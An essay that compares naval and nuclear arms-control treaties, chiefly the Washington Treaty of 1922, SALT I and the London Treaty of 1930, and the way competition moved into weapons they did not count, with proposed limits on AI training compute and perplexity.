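# Arms treaties that moved competition into unregulated weapons, and the parallel with limits on AI computing power

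## What a treaty counts and how competition can move elsewhere

In arms control agreements, states limit the weapons they develop, build or use. Some agreements ban a weapon outright. Others cap something the parties can count or measure, called the counted unit, such as the tonnage of their battleships or the number of their missile silos. A government can obey the cap and still compete through redirection, which means moving money and engineers from the capped weapons into ones the cap does not cover.

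The two best-known cases are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement of 1972, SALT I. The Washington treaty limited battleships, and the naval powers went on to race in cruisers. SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries went on to load several warheads onto each missile. Proposals to limit the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model raise the same worry that competition will move to whatever the limit does not cover, although no such limit is in force.

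Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas, but only when it was released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops killed soldiers with chlorine released from canisters. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the rule technically allowed this.

### Ships, missiles and computing power

The largest warships of the 1920s, called capital ships, were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers usually gave up some armour for speed. The 1922 treaty, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, defines a future capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. (Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.) Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that scouted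 for the fleet and guarded or raided trade. Those built right up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns were called treaty cruisers. The treaty dealt separately with aircraft carriers, which launched and landed planes.

A launcher is what a missile is fired from, such as a silo or a submarine tube, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive the missile carries. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The numbers of launchers, missiles and warheads can differ. One missile can carry several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to its own target. One launcher can also have spare missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* notes that arms controllers once allowed for the possibility that crews could reload a mobile launcher in under four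 hours.

AI developers train a model by running data through large numbers of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal settings until it performs well. This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one calculation on two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Lamberth and Scharre note that a single task at inference generally takes much less compute than training did, though a model with many users performs a great many tasks. A compute cap would ban training any model with more than a stated number of FLOP. A compute threshold only triggers duties, such as reporting, at a given level.

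### Why negotiators count hulls and silos

A rule is worth little to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is following it. During the Cold War, neither superpower would let the other's inspectors roam its territory, so, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research went into ways of verifying an agreement from outside. The two sides came to rely mainly on satellites, which can detect a missile silo or a submarine under construction but not what is under a missile's nose cone. The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

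Lamberth and Scharre see a general habit of regulating what inspectors can check, even when governments fear something else. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, including ones with conventional warheads, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. Checking is even harder with AI, since a weapon with advanced software may look just like one without it, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Chips, however, are physical objects, and large numbers of them sit in data centres that draw a lot of power. This is a large part of the appeal of using compute as the unit a treaty counts.

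The parties to a treaty must be able to see what it limits, and they must also agree on what counts as one unit. In 1922 even the definition of a ship's weight was disputed. A navy that had to cross the Pacific needed to carry more fuel than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, so a limit that included fuel would have left it less weight for guns or armour. The compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and stocked for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, no ship was ever in that condition.

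Negotiators count things like hulls and silos as proxies for military power or the danger of war, and these proxies can be inaccurate. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, counted each heavy bomber as one weapon, however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) applied that rule to the forces of the day and found that it left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. The United States had wanted to count real bomber loads, but Russia refused, in order to keep inspectors out of the weapons bunkers at its bomber bases, so the two countries accepted a less accurate count in order to have one at all.

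AI developers are having their own version of this argument. Training compute measures effort rather than result, and algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per FLOP, keeps changing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested counting something else. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. Critics found trouble with the unit at once:

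- On the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models cut each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and spoils a simple comparison. It is the fuel problem of 1922 again.
- Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan's figures put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead of its o3 on pretraining but behind it on overall capability, at 137 points to 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

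A ceiling on pretraining alone would encourage redirection, because it would give companies a reason to put more into reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### Limits on numbers and limits on quality

A treaty can limit how many weapons a state has or how good each one may be. The 1922 treaty did both, unevenly. It limited quality by barring any capital ship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying a gun larger than 16 inches, according to the official text in the treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924). It limited quantity by capping each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage, at 135,000 tons for the United States and the British Empire and 81,000 for Japan. For cruisers, it limited the size of each ship but not the number of ships.

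SALT I, by contrast, froze the number of missile launchers but expressly permitted "modernization and replacement" of the missiles in them (Article IV, text at the Nuclear Threat Initiative). Thomas Schelling, an early theorist of arms control, complained in 1985 that this had become the pattern. According to Cameron (2020) in *What History Can Teach*, Schelling thought negotiators had haggled over numbers while leaving accuracy, speed of delivery and warheads per target unrestricted, even though these were what might tempt someone to strike first.

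A compute cap would resemble the cruiser rule more than the SALT freeze, because it would limit the size of each training run but not the number of smaller runs a company may carry out.

### Redirection, cheating and withdrawal

People who say that a treaty "failed" often don't distinguish between cheating, withdrawal and redirection. Cheating means breaking the rule, usually in secret, as interwar Japan did with the Mogami-class cruisers, which Naval Gazing ranks as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Withdrawal means leaving the agreement openly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, let either party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, and the United States used that clause in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces the clause to American officials who wanted a way out once missile defence looked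 more promising. Redirection means competing in weapons the treaty doesn't limit, while staying in the treaty and keeping its terms.

Cheating and redirection also need different remedies. Better inspection catches cheating, but it can't stop a country from building cruisers that the treaty allows. Only counting a wider or better-chosen unit deals with redirection, and a wider unit is usually harder to check.

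In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. SALT I barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, and they agreed to limit any increase in a silo's dimensions to 10–15 per cent. They never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The American delegation stated unilaterally that it would count anything much bigger than the largest existing light missile. The Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, at about 100, without enlarging the silos beyond the agreed margin. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study from the conservative Heritage Foundation, strongly criticised this but acknowledged that the new missiles broke only the spirit of the agreement as Americans understood it, not its letter. The State Department also found no violation. By the definitions above, this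 was redirection into missile size, and American negotiators had noticed the gap and protested about it before the agreement was signed.

### Four questions for each case

Cruisers multiplied after 1922 and warheads after 1972, but this does not show that a treaty caused either increase. It matters whether the uncounted category was already growing before the limit, because rivals also have other reasons to change weapons. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the American turn to more advanced weapons in the 1970s to the loss of the country's numerical lead over the Soviet Union, which would have been a motive with or without a treaty.

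A limit may still have added to growth that began before it. Finding out requires a comparison with a world in which nobody signed, which historians can only approximate from budgets, design papers and the timing of orders. A limit can add to growth in at least two ways. It can free resources. By the US Navy's account, the 1922 treaty encouraged its signatories to turn some unfinished battleship and battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. A limit can also lead governments to make concessions to its critics. Cameron argues that American governments modernised their nuclear forces partly to win over hawks at home and to reassure allies who distrusted the treaties.

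If the limit did add to the growth, that still leaves open whether total cost or danger rose or fell. In an invented example, a navy's big ships each cost 10 and have a strength of 10, while its small ships each cost 4 and have a strength of 3. Without a treaty, the navy would build ten of each. A treaty that caps big ships at six saves it 40, and it can spend none, half or all of that on extra small ships.

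| | Big ships | Small ships | Cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 10 | 140 | 130 |
| Cap, no savings shifted | 6 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Cap, half the savings shifted | 6 | 15 | 120 | 105 |
| Cap, all the savings shifted | 6 | 20 | 140 | 120 |

If the navy shifts half the savings to small ships, its small-ship fleet grows by 50 per cent. The navy as a whole is still cheaper and about a fifth weaker than it would have been without the treaty, but anyone who looked only at small ships would see a new arms race and blame the treaty. Regaining its old strength would take 14 extra small ships at a cost of 56, which is 16 more than the navy saved under the cap.

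The result does depend on how much strength a fleet gains by shifting its savings to small ships. If an invention raised a small ship's strength to 5, the fleet without a treaty would have a strength of 150, and the fleet that shifted all its savings would have 160. A limit can therefore increase a fleet's total strength if it pushes effort towards the more potent weapon.

Danger also has to be judged separately from strength. Arms control usually aims to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for, and these aims can conflict. According to a report from the Federation of American Scientists, the political scientist Samuel Huntington held that races in quality are safer than races in quantity. Schelling's complaint about SALT suggests the opposite. A limit's effects can also change over time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,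 Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that progress outside pretraining would make a perplexity limit incomplete rather than harmful, and that the limit would still slow AI development. But they also warn that companies would accumulate better training methods they were not yet using, so progress could jump if the limit lapsed.

Finally, treaties differ in whether the negotiators knew of the gap and accepted it. In the case of Ypres they seem not to have known. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the weakness of the early gas rules to a failure to foresee how the technology would develop. In other cases the negotiators knew of the gap and accepted it. Maurer describes a school of arms control that treats agreements as a way to steer a rivalry, for example away from the number of weapons and toward their quality, where one's own side expects to win. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned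 nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued for the treaty by telling the Senate that the United States was better at underground testing and could increase its lead.

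## The Washington Treaty of 1922 and the cruiser race

By the end of the First World War the three largest naval powers had planned more capital ships than any of them could comfortably pay for. In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers, ten scout cruisers, 50 destroyers and 67 submarines. In 1919 the General Board, the committee of admirals that advised the American navy secretary, asked to double this programme. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain still had the most ships, but they were getting old. According to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982), the Admiralty estimated that by 1925 Britain would have one capital ship designed since the Battle of Jutland in 1916, against twelve American and eight Japanese. The Admiralty wanted eight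 more, which would cost £84 million, about as much as the whole navy was spending in a year.

The money for all this was doubtful. Britain had roughly halved its naval budget two years running. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer and historian writing in 1991, notes that Congress rejected the 1919 expansion, slowed the 1916 programme and cut the navy's pay budget below what it needed to man its existing ships. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had drawn up the eight-eight plan himself. Costlow (2022) recounts in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that when Katō heard of the American invitation to a conference, he said there was "no chance" of building the planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan.

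### What the five powers agreed

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference with a list of the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. The treaty of February 1922 kept most of his plan for capital ships. The last column of the table gives the tonnage of old, unfinished and planned capital ships that each of the three main powers gave up. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, cites these totals in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

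| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships given up (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 | |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 | |

With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start new capital ships for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech. The treaty, as published by the Foreign Office, let the United States finish two nearly completed battleships and Britain build two new ones. France and Italy could begin replacing their capital ships in 1927. Ships on the scrapping list had to be made unfit for war within six months. Within eighteen months, their owners had to sink them, break them up or, for one ship at a time, convert them into targets. The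 treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to leave, according to the American copy in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

The carrier limits were generous. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, and each navy could also convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. By Hoffman's figures, the United States then had one carrier of 12,000 tons and Japan had one of 7,500. Each country's limit on total carrier tonnage was therefore about eleven times what it owned.

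Only two short articles of the treaty covered cruisers. They limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a country could build.

### Why smaller ships stayed unlimited

Hughes had wanted to extend the ratio between the fleets to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, accepted the battleship figures but objected to extending the ratio. He argued that Britain's need for cruisers depended on its trade routes and colonies, not on how many cruisers other countries owned.

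This argument had some merit. A battle fleet needs to be about as strong as the fleet it may have to fight, so two rivals can both feel safe at rough equality. Trade is harder to protect. In 1914 and 1915 Britain had needed many ships to hunt down a few German raiders, and a country with a lot of merchant shipping could reasonably want far more cruisers than its enemy had. But a cruiser that can guard trade can also attack it, so the cruisers one navy wanted for safety looked like a threat to other navies.

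France was the first to object to limits on smaller ships, which spared the British from having to reject them openly. Hughes had offered France 175,000 tons of capital ships, and its delegation had asked for 350,000. Hughes bypassed the delegates and appealed to the prime minister, Aristide Briand, who accepted the lower figure but compensated the French navy by refusing any limit on smaller ships. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, even accepted an American figure of 450,000 tons for smaller vessels. According to Hall, Balfour meant only the ships that worked with the battle fleet, not the cruisers that patrolled the trade routes. The Americans went home thinking that Britain had agreed to equality in everything, and nobody corrected them before the next conference.

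The negotiators knew about the gap, having tried and failed to close it, but they misjudged how much it mattered. Most navies had more small warships left over from the war than they could man, and Hall notes that the powers were not yet competing over cruisers. Insisting on closing the gap might also have lost them the agreement on battleships. Hughes nevertheless told the conference that the treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armament.

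The cruiser limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns came from ships that already existed. Naval Gazing traces them to Britain's Hawkins class, begun in 1917, which was just under both limits at 9,750 tons and with 7.5-inch guns. The limits also suited the Americans. *AHC/WI*, a thread on an alternate-history forum, quotes Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers* on a conversation in January 1920 in which an American admiral told a British officer that nothing smaller could carry enough fuel to be much use in the Pacific. The limits were therefore at the top of what anyone was building or seriously planning, while most cruisers in service at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons.

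### How the ceiling became the standard design

The treaty did not cap each navy's total cruiser tonnage, so building bigger cruisers cost more money but did not reduce the number a navy was allowed. Bigger ships also had an advantage in a fight. A 6-inch gun fired a shell of about 100 pounds roughly ten miles, while an 8-inch gun fired one of about 250 pounds more than 14 miles, although at a slower rate. A navy that stopped at 7,000 tons risked meeting a 10,000-ton ship that could hit first and harder, and the treaty prohibited cruisers above 10,000 tons. According to an article on the student history site StMU Research Scholars, the maximum size had in effect become the minimum.

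Designers then had to fit everything they wanted into 10,000 tons, and they usually sacrificed armour. A plan that American designers drew in November 1923 had twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots, with no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the protected post from which officers commanded the ship in battle. It was still too heavy and too costly, according to Shipscribe's page on the original drawing, *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*. About January 1925 the navy's construction bureau produced a version with nine guns and slightly less speed, to show the General Board roughly what it would have to give up. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8* describes it as one of many variations. The navy settled on ten guns and about 32 knots for the Pensacola class, its first treaty cruisers.

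Some navies evaded the limit by building ships heavier than they admitted. Hoffman says that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. That is 30 per cent of the limit, which is about the most a navy could hide by giving false figures for how deep a ship sat in the water, according to Naval Gazing. The Americans bent the rules more openly. The treaty let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against bombs and torpedoes to their existing capital ships, and the US Navy decided that this also covered the two battlecruisers it was turning into carriers. It listed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons, though they displaced 36,000.

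Britain was the quickest to build. Between 1922 and 1927 it laid down (that is, started building) thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300, all with 8-inch guns. Japan began with four ships of 7,100 tons and six 8-inch guns, which it completed in 1926 and 1927, and then moved up to 10,000. Congress authorised eight American treaty cruisers in 1924. When President Coolidge left the money for the last three out of the budget for 1927, Congress put it back. France and Italy built treaty cruisers too. Hall gives these figures for the three main powers in 1926:

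| | All cruisers, built and building | Total tons | 10,000-ton ships being built | Authorised or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

The totals overstate U.S. strength because many American cruisers were old. Hoffman counts 214,000 tons of modern ships in service or under construction in 1927 for Japan and 155,000 for the United States.

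### The Geneva conference of 1927

Coolidge wanted to hold down spending, and Congress was discussing ten more cruisers. In February 1927 he invited the other four powers to a second conference. France and Italy refused because they would discuss navies only together with armies and air forces. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June.

The American proposal applied the battleship ratio to the smaller classes and gave the United States and Britain between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers each. Each navy could choose its own ships within its total. The Americans intended to choose large ones with 8-inch guns, because they had few overseas bases and wanted range.

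The British wanted the opposite, a large number of cheap ships. Their plan applied the ratio to 10,000-ton cruisers only. All later cruisers would be smaller, with 6-inch guns, and each country would have as many as it needed. The Admiralty had worked out that Britain needed 70:

- 25 would serve with the battle fleet, at a rate of five for every three battleships.
- 45 would protect trade. At any time about 12 of these would be refitting or refuelling, which left roughly one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network of trade routes.

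By the same method, with trade measured by the shipping at sea on a single day, the United States would need 47 cruisers and Japan 21.

Hall is sceptical of this arithmetic, with reason. Submarines had come closest to starving Britain in the war, and the defence against them was destroyers with depth charges. It also looked odd for Britain to argue for small cruisers just after laying down thirteen of the largest kind. The Americans suspected that the British wanted to stop construction of big cruisers while Britain was ahead. But the British had one good argument, which was that if the powers limited only total tonnage, every new cruiser would be a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns, and the cost and firepower of each navy would rise. This had been happening for five years.

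The naval advisers made matters worse in July. On the 5th, Admiral Hilary Jones said that the United States would not discuss more than 400,000 tons of cruisers and must have twenty-five ships of 10,000 tons. The secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, had not known of this demand, and his government was planning eighteen. The next day the British announced their figure of 70 cruisers. Estimates of their total weight ranged from 462,000 to 596,000 tons, and Kellogg said that accepting such a total would make the administration a laughing stock.

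The conference still came fairly close to an agreement. In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that the British thought the Americans might accept. It would have limited Britain to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, plus another quarter of that tonnage in ships past their replacement age, and allowed Britain and Japan 8-inch cruisers in a ratio of twelve to eight. In London, Beatty and Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, opposed it. The cabinet called its delegates home and then declared that it could not treat equality with the United States as a permanent principle. When the delegates returned to Geneva, they offered a revised plan that limited new small cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. The Americans calculated that it would still give Britain at least 426,000 tons of cruisers, more than it already had, and they would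 not give up the 8-inch gun. The conference closed on 4 August without an agreement, and Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government.

The chairman of the US House naval committee introduced a bill for 71 ships, including 25 cruisers, at a cost of $740 million. Public opposition and worries about the cost cut it down to 15 cruisers and one carrier for about $275 million. The House passed this in March 1928, but churches and peace societies organised against it and the Senate postponed it. In July Britain provoked the Americans again by announcing a private understanding with France that would have limited 8-inch cruisers, which the Americans wanted, but not 6-inch cruisers, which Britain wanted. Coolidge responded with an angry speech on the tenth anniversary of the Armistice, urging the Senate to act. The Senate passed the bill in February 1929 by 68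 votes to 12.

### Cruisers before the treaty

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, concluded in 1971 that the treaty had "channelled competition" into cruisers, destroyers and submarines (quoted in Gray, *The Urge to Compete*, 1974). Krepon agrees that the treaty moved the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and therefore calls the ten-year holiday "a fiction". That goes too far, because the navies did observe the holiday on battleships. Hoffman notes that Japan completed no new battleships in the fifteen years the holiday eventually lasted.

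Bull also puts the American start too early. In the passage Gray quotes, he says that all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum size within two years of the treaty. But at that point Congress had not yet authorised any, and the designers were still arguing about guns and armour in early 1925. The timing matters because a simultaneous rush would suggest that the treaty was the cause. Instead, Britain and Japan seem to have built first, and the Americans followed when they saw themselves falling behind.

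Navies were already building or planning big cruisers before 1922. Britain had the Hawkins class. Friedman records that the U.S. Navy's General Board recommended thirty cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1920. According to Takao, a contributor to a Second World War forum who cites the standard histories, the Japanese navy had agreed the general design of its 7,100-ton cruisers about six months before the signing. Hall writes that cruisers at the end of the First World War were under the same pressure to grow as battleships, because each navy wanted its own to beat the other side's. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) therefore gives the conference too much credit for "creating" the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

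### How much the treaty added

The Americans had wanted cruisers like these since 1920, but a plan for thirty came to nothing and a reduced plan for five failed in 1921. Congress then authorised eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. The end of battleship building is a plausible part of the reason for this change. Legislators who wanted a strong navy could no longer vote for battleships, so they voted for the strongest ships still allowed. Hall makes this point about the whole American challenge to Britain, which after 1922 had to rely on smaller ships, above all cruisers.

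The evidence from Japan is more direct. Costlow quotes the naval historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships, which is a clear case of redirection. The ships' sizes also fit this, since Japan's cruiser design from before the treaty was 7,100 tons and its next designs went up to the treaty limit.

But Britain and the United States also had reasons to build cruisers that had nothing to do with the treaty. The United States had built none during the war, and Britain still had long trade routes to protect. A navy with more battleships would also have wanted more cruisers to scout for them, so navies might have built plenty of cruisers even without the treaty.

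Costlow draws two lessons from 1922 that are hard to reconcile. One is that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made, and the other is that the limit on battleships pushed the competition into cruisers. If the governments were going to cancel their battleships anyway, the money and shipyards would have been free for cruisers without the treaty, so it deserves little of the blame for the cruisers. If the treaty did stop a battleship race, it deserves more of that blame, but also credit for a much larger saving. The evidence about budgets favours the first view for the full programmes of 1916 to 1921, which no government was going to complete. It's less clear that every government would have stopped building capital ships altogether for ten years without a promise that the others would stop too.

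The treaty's clearest effect was on design. It gave all five navies the same target size for cruisers, and each knew that its rivals' next ships could be that big. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who wrote that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. Still, without a limit cruisers might have grown even larger. Battleships had gone from about 10,000 tons to more than 40,000 in little over a decade. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that it was better to face a Japanese cruiser that secretly weighed 12,000 tons than one that openly weighed 20,000 tons and carried 10-inch guns.

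The case is weaker for destroyers and submarines, because navies already had reason enough to build both. The First World War had shown how dangerous submarines were and how many destroyers it took to fight them. Roskill still thought the limits on battleships encouraged navies to build more of both.

### What the battleships would have cost

The works cited here contain no full account of the spending, but they allow a rough comparison of Britain's savings on capital ships with the cost of its cruisers. The eight capital ships that the Admiralty wanted would have cost £10.5 million each. The treaty allowed two, so Britain saved about £63 million on the other six. The American act of 1929 put the cost of sixteen ships at $275 million, which gives a cruiser price of about $17 million, or £3.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. At that price, the fourteen 8-inch cruisers that Britain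 laid down by 1927 would have cost about £50 million.

So even if Britain had built every one of those cruisers because of the treaty, which it did not, it would still have saved money. This estimate is rough, because prices fell during the 1920s, which makes the battleships look more expensive by comparison, and because the Treasury might never have paid for all eight. It also leaves out what Britain saved by no longer manning and repairing the old ships it scrapped.

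The tonnage supports the same conclusion. The three main powers gave up nearly 1.8 million tons of capital ships. By 1926 they had 31 cruisers of 10,000 tons under construction or planned, and the American act of 1929 added fifteen. These cruisers totaled 460,000 tons, about a quarter of what the powers gave up. Many of the abandoned battleships were old and others existed only on paper, so the real reduction was smaller, but the cruisers still fell far short of replacing battleships ton for ton. Hoffman adds that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty and stayed near there until 1934. Because 1918 was a war year, the comparison exaggerates the fall, but the new cruisers evidently did not bring spending back up.

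### Whether the cruiser race made war more likely

The quarrel over cruisers harmed relations between Britain and the United States. In November 1928 the *Manchester Guardian* wrote that the two countries had not been on such bad terms for many years, and that spring the US Navy's planners had urged more work on their plans for a war with Britain. The treaty did not cause all of this hostility. In 1919, when the quarrel was about battleships, President Wilson's envoy Edward House compared it to the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the war. The treaty settled most of that dispute, but the rest, over cruisers, continued until the powers agreed to limit them in London in 1930.

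The gap helped Japan in the Pacific, where it overtook the United States in modern cruisers. Hoffman blames Congress for this, since the treaty allowed the United States to build as many as Japan did. He also doubts that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers decided any battle in the Second World War. Japan won its early night actions through better training, tactics and weapons.

The treaty may have changed naval war more through aircraft carriers than through cruisers. It did limit carriers, so this was not strictly redirection, but the ceiling was so high that for years it encouraged carrier building more than it restrained it. The US Navy's General Board ranked battleship modernisation first in its budget requests and new carriers last. Hoffman argues that without the treaty, the Navy would have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers. Instead it completed them as large carriers,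 the forerunners of the ships that later helped win the war against Japan.

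## The London Treaty of 1930 and the limits on cruisers

The five powers that had signed the Washington treaty met again in London in January 1930 to settle what the Geneva conference of 1927 had left open. According to Naval Gazing, they did better this time because nobody wanted a second public failure and the world economy had just collapsed, leaving governments short of money. The treaty they signed on 22 April extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and retired nine older capital ships, leaving the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine.

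### Two classes of cruiser

According to Ramold's *London Naval Treaty* (2022), the Americans still wanted a few heavily armed cruisers, the British wanted many lighter ones, and Japan wanted many heavily armed ones to support its smaller battle fleet. The treaty resolved this by giving each navy two separate allowances.

The treaty text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defines a cruiser as any surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that displaces more than 1,850 tons or has a gun larger than 5.1 inches. Cruisers with a gun larger than 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers, and the rest as light cruisers. The two classes were separated only by gun size, so a light cruiser could displace 10,000 tons, as much as a heavy one. The table shows the tonnage each navy was allowed at the end of 1936.

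| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

All three navies gave something up. Britain's two cruiser allowances totalled 339,000 tons, a fifth less than its last offer at Geneva, which the Americans had calculated at 426,000 tons. Congress had authorised 23 American treaty cruisers, but the new limit was 18. Japan could not start another heavy cruiser, because the four 7,100-ton ships and eight 10,000-ton ships it had already built or begun used up its whole heavy-cruiser allowance.

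Japan's naval staff had calculated that the navy needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in its home waters. The treaty allowed Japan only 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly and could finish only one of them before the treaty expired. Until then, Japan would in practice have roughly 70 per cent of the American tonnage. The United States could also exchange any of those three ships for 15,166 tons of light cruisers, a rate of about a ton and a half of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser.

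The limits on destroyers and submarines were new. A destroyer could displace up to 1,850 tons and carry guns of up to 5.1 inches, but no more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons. Submarines could displace up to 2,000 tons, though each navy was allowed three larger ones. A government that started or finished a ship in the newly limited classes had a month to tell the others the ship's size and the size of its largest gun.

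France and Italy signed the treaty but took no part in the limits on total tonnage, and the UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) records that they ratified it only in November 1936. Both were building ships between a destroyer and a cruiser in size. This mattered most to Britain, their neighbour, and the treaty addressed it with what became known as the escalator clause. If a party bound by the tonnage limits decided that construction by a country outside them threatened its security, it could announce how much extra tonnage it needed, in which classes and why, and then build it. The other two parties bound by the limits could then increase the same classes in proportion. The clause gave no similar right to a party worried about what another was building within the limits.

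### Fifteen guns on a light cruiser

The treaty left Japan no room for more heavy cruisers, so it turned to light ones. It laid down *Mogami* in October 1931 and later built three more ships of the same class. All four had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. The treaty limited the size of a light cruiser's guns but not their number, so Japan could legally redirect competition into the number of guns on each ship.

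Japan understated the weight of its four Mogami-class cruisers. It declared 8,500 tons for each ship, but the design came to 9,500 and the finished ships to about 11,000. Under the Washington rules, a navy that lied about a cruiser's weight could build a better cruiser. Now that total tonnage was limited too, the lie also left room for more ships. Across the four Mogamis, Japan hid about 10,000 tons, a tenth of its light-cruiser allowance. In 1935 the Royal Navy's chief ship designer remarked that the Japanese must be either lying or building their ships out of cardboard. The ships were in fact both heavier than declared and structurally weak. Firing trials cracked the welds in the hull, and the weight of the guns and upper works made the ships unstable until the navy widened them, which reduced their speed by about two knots.

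The designers had also planned for the navy to replace the 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones. The navy did so from 1939, after the limits had lapsed, which made the four ships heavy cruisers.

The American counterpart was the Brooklyn class, which also carried fifteen 6-inch guns in five triple turrets and displaced just under 10,000 tons. The class was only partly a response to the Japanese ships, although Naval History and Heritage Command's *Brooklyn III (CL-40)* describes it as one. According to Navy General Board, a website on warship history, the Americans began work on a new 6-inch cruiser in 1930, the year before Japan laid down *Mogami*. They wanted a large hull because the ship had to cross the Pacific. They adapted one from their latest heavy cruisers and took only the number of guns from the Japanese.

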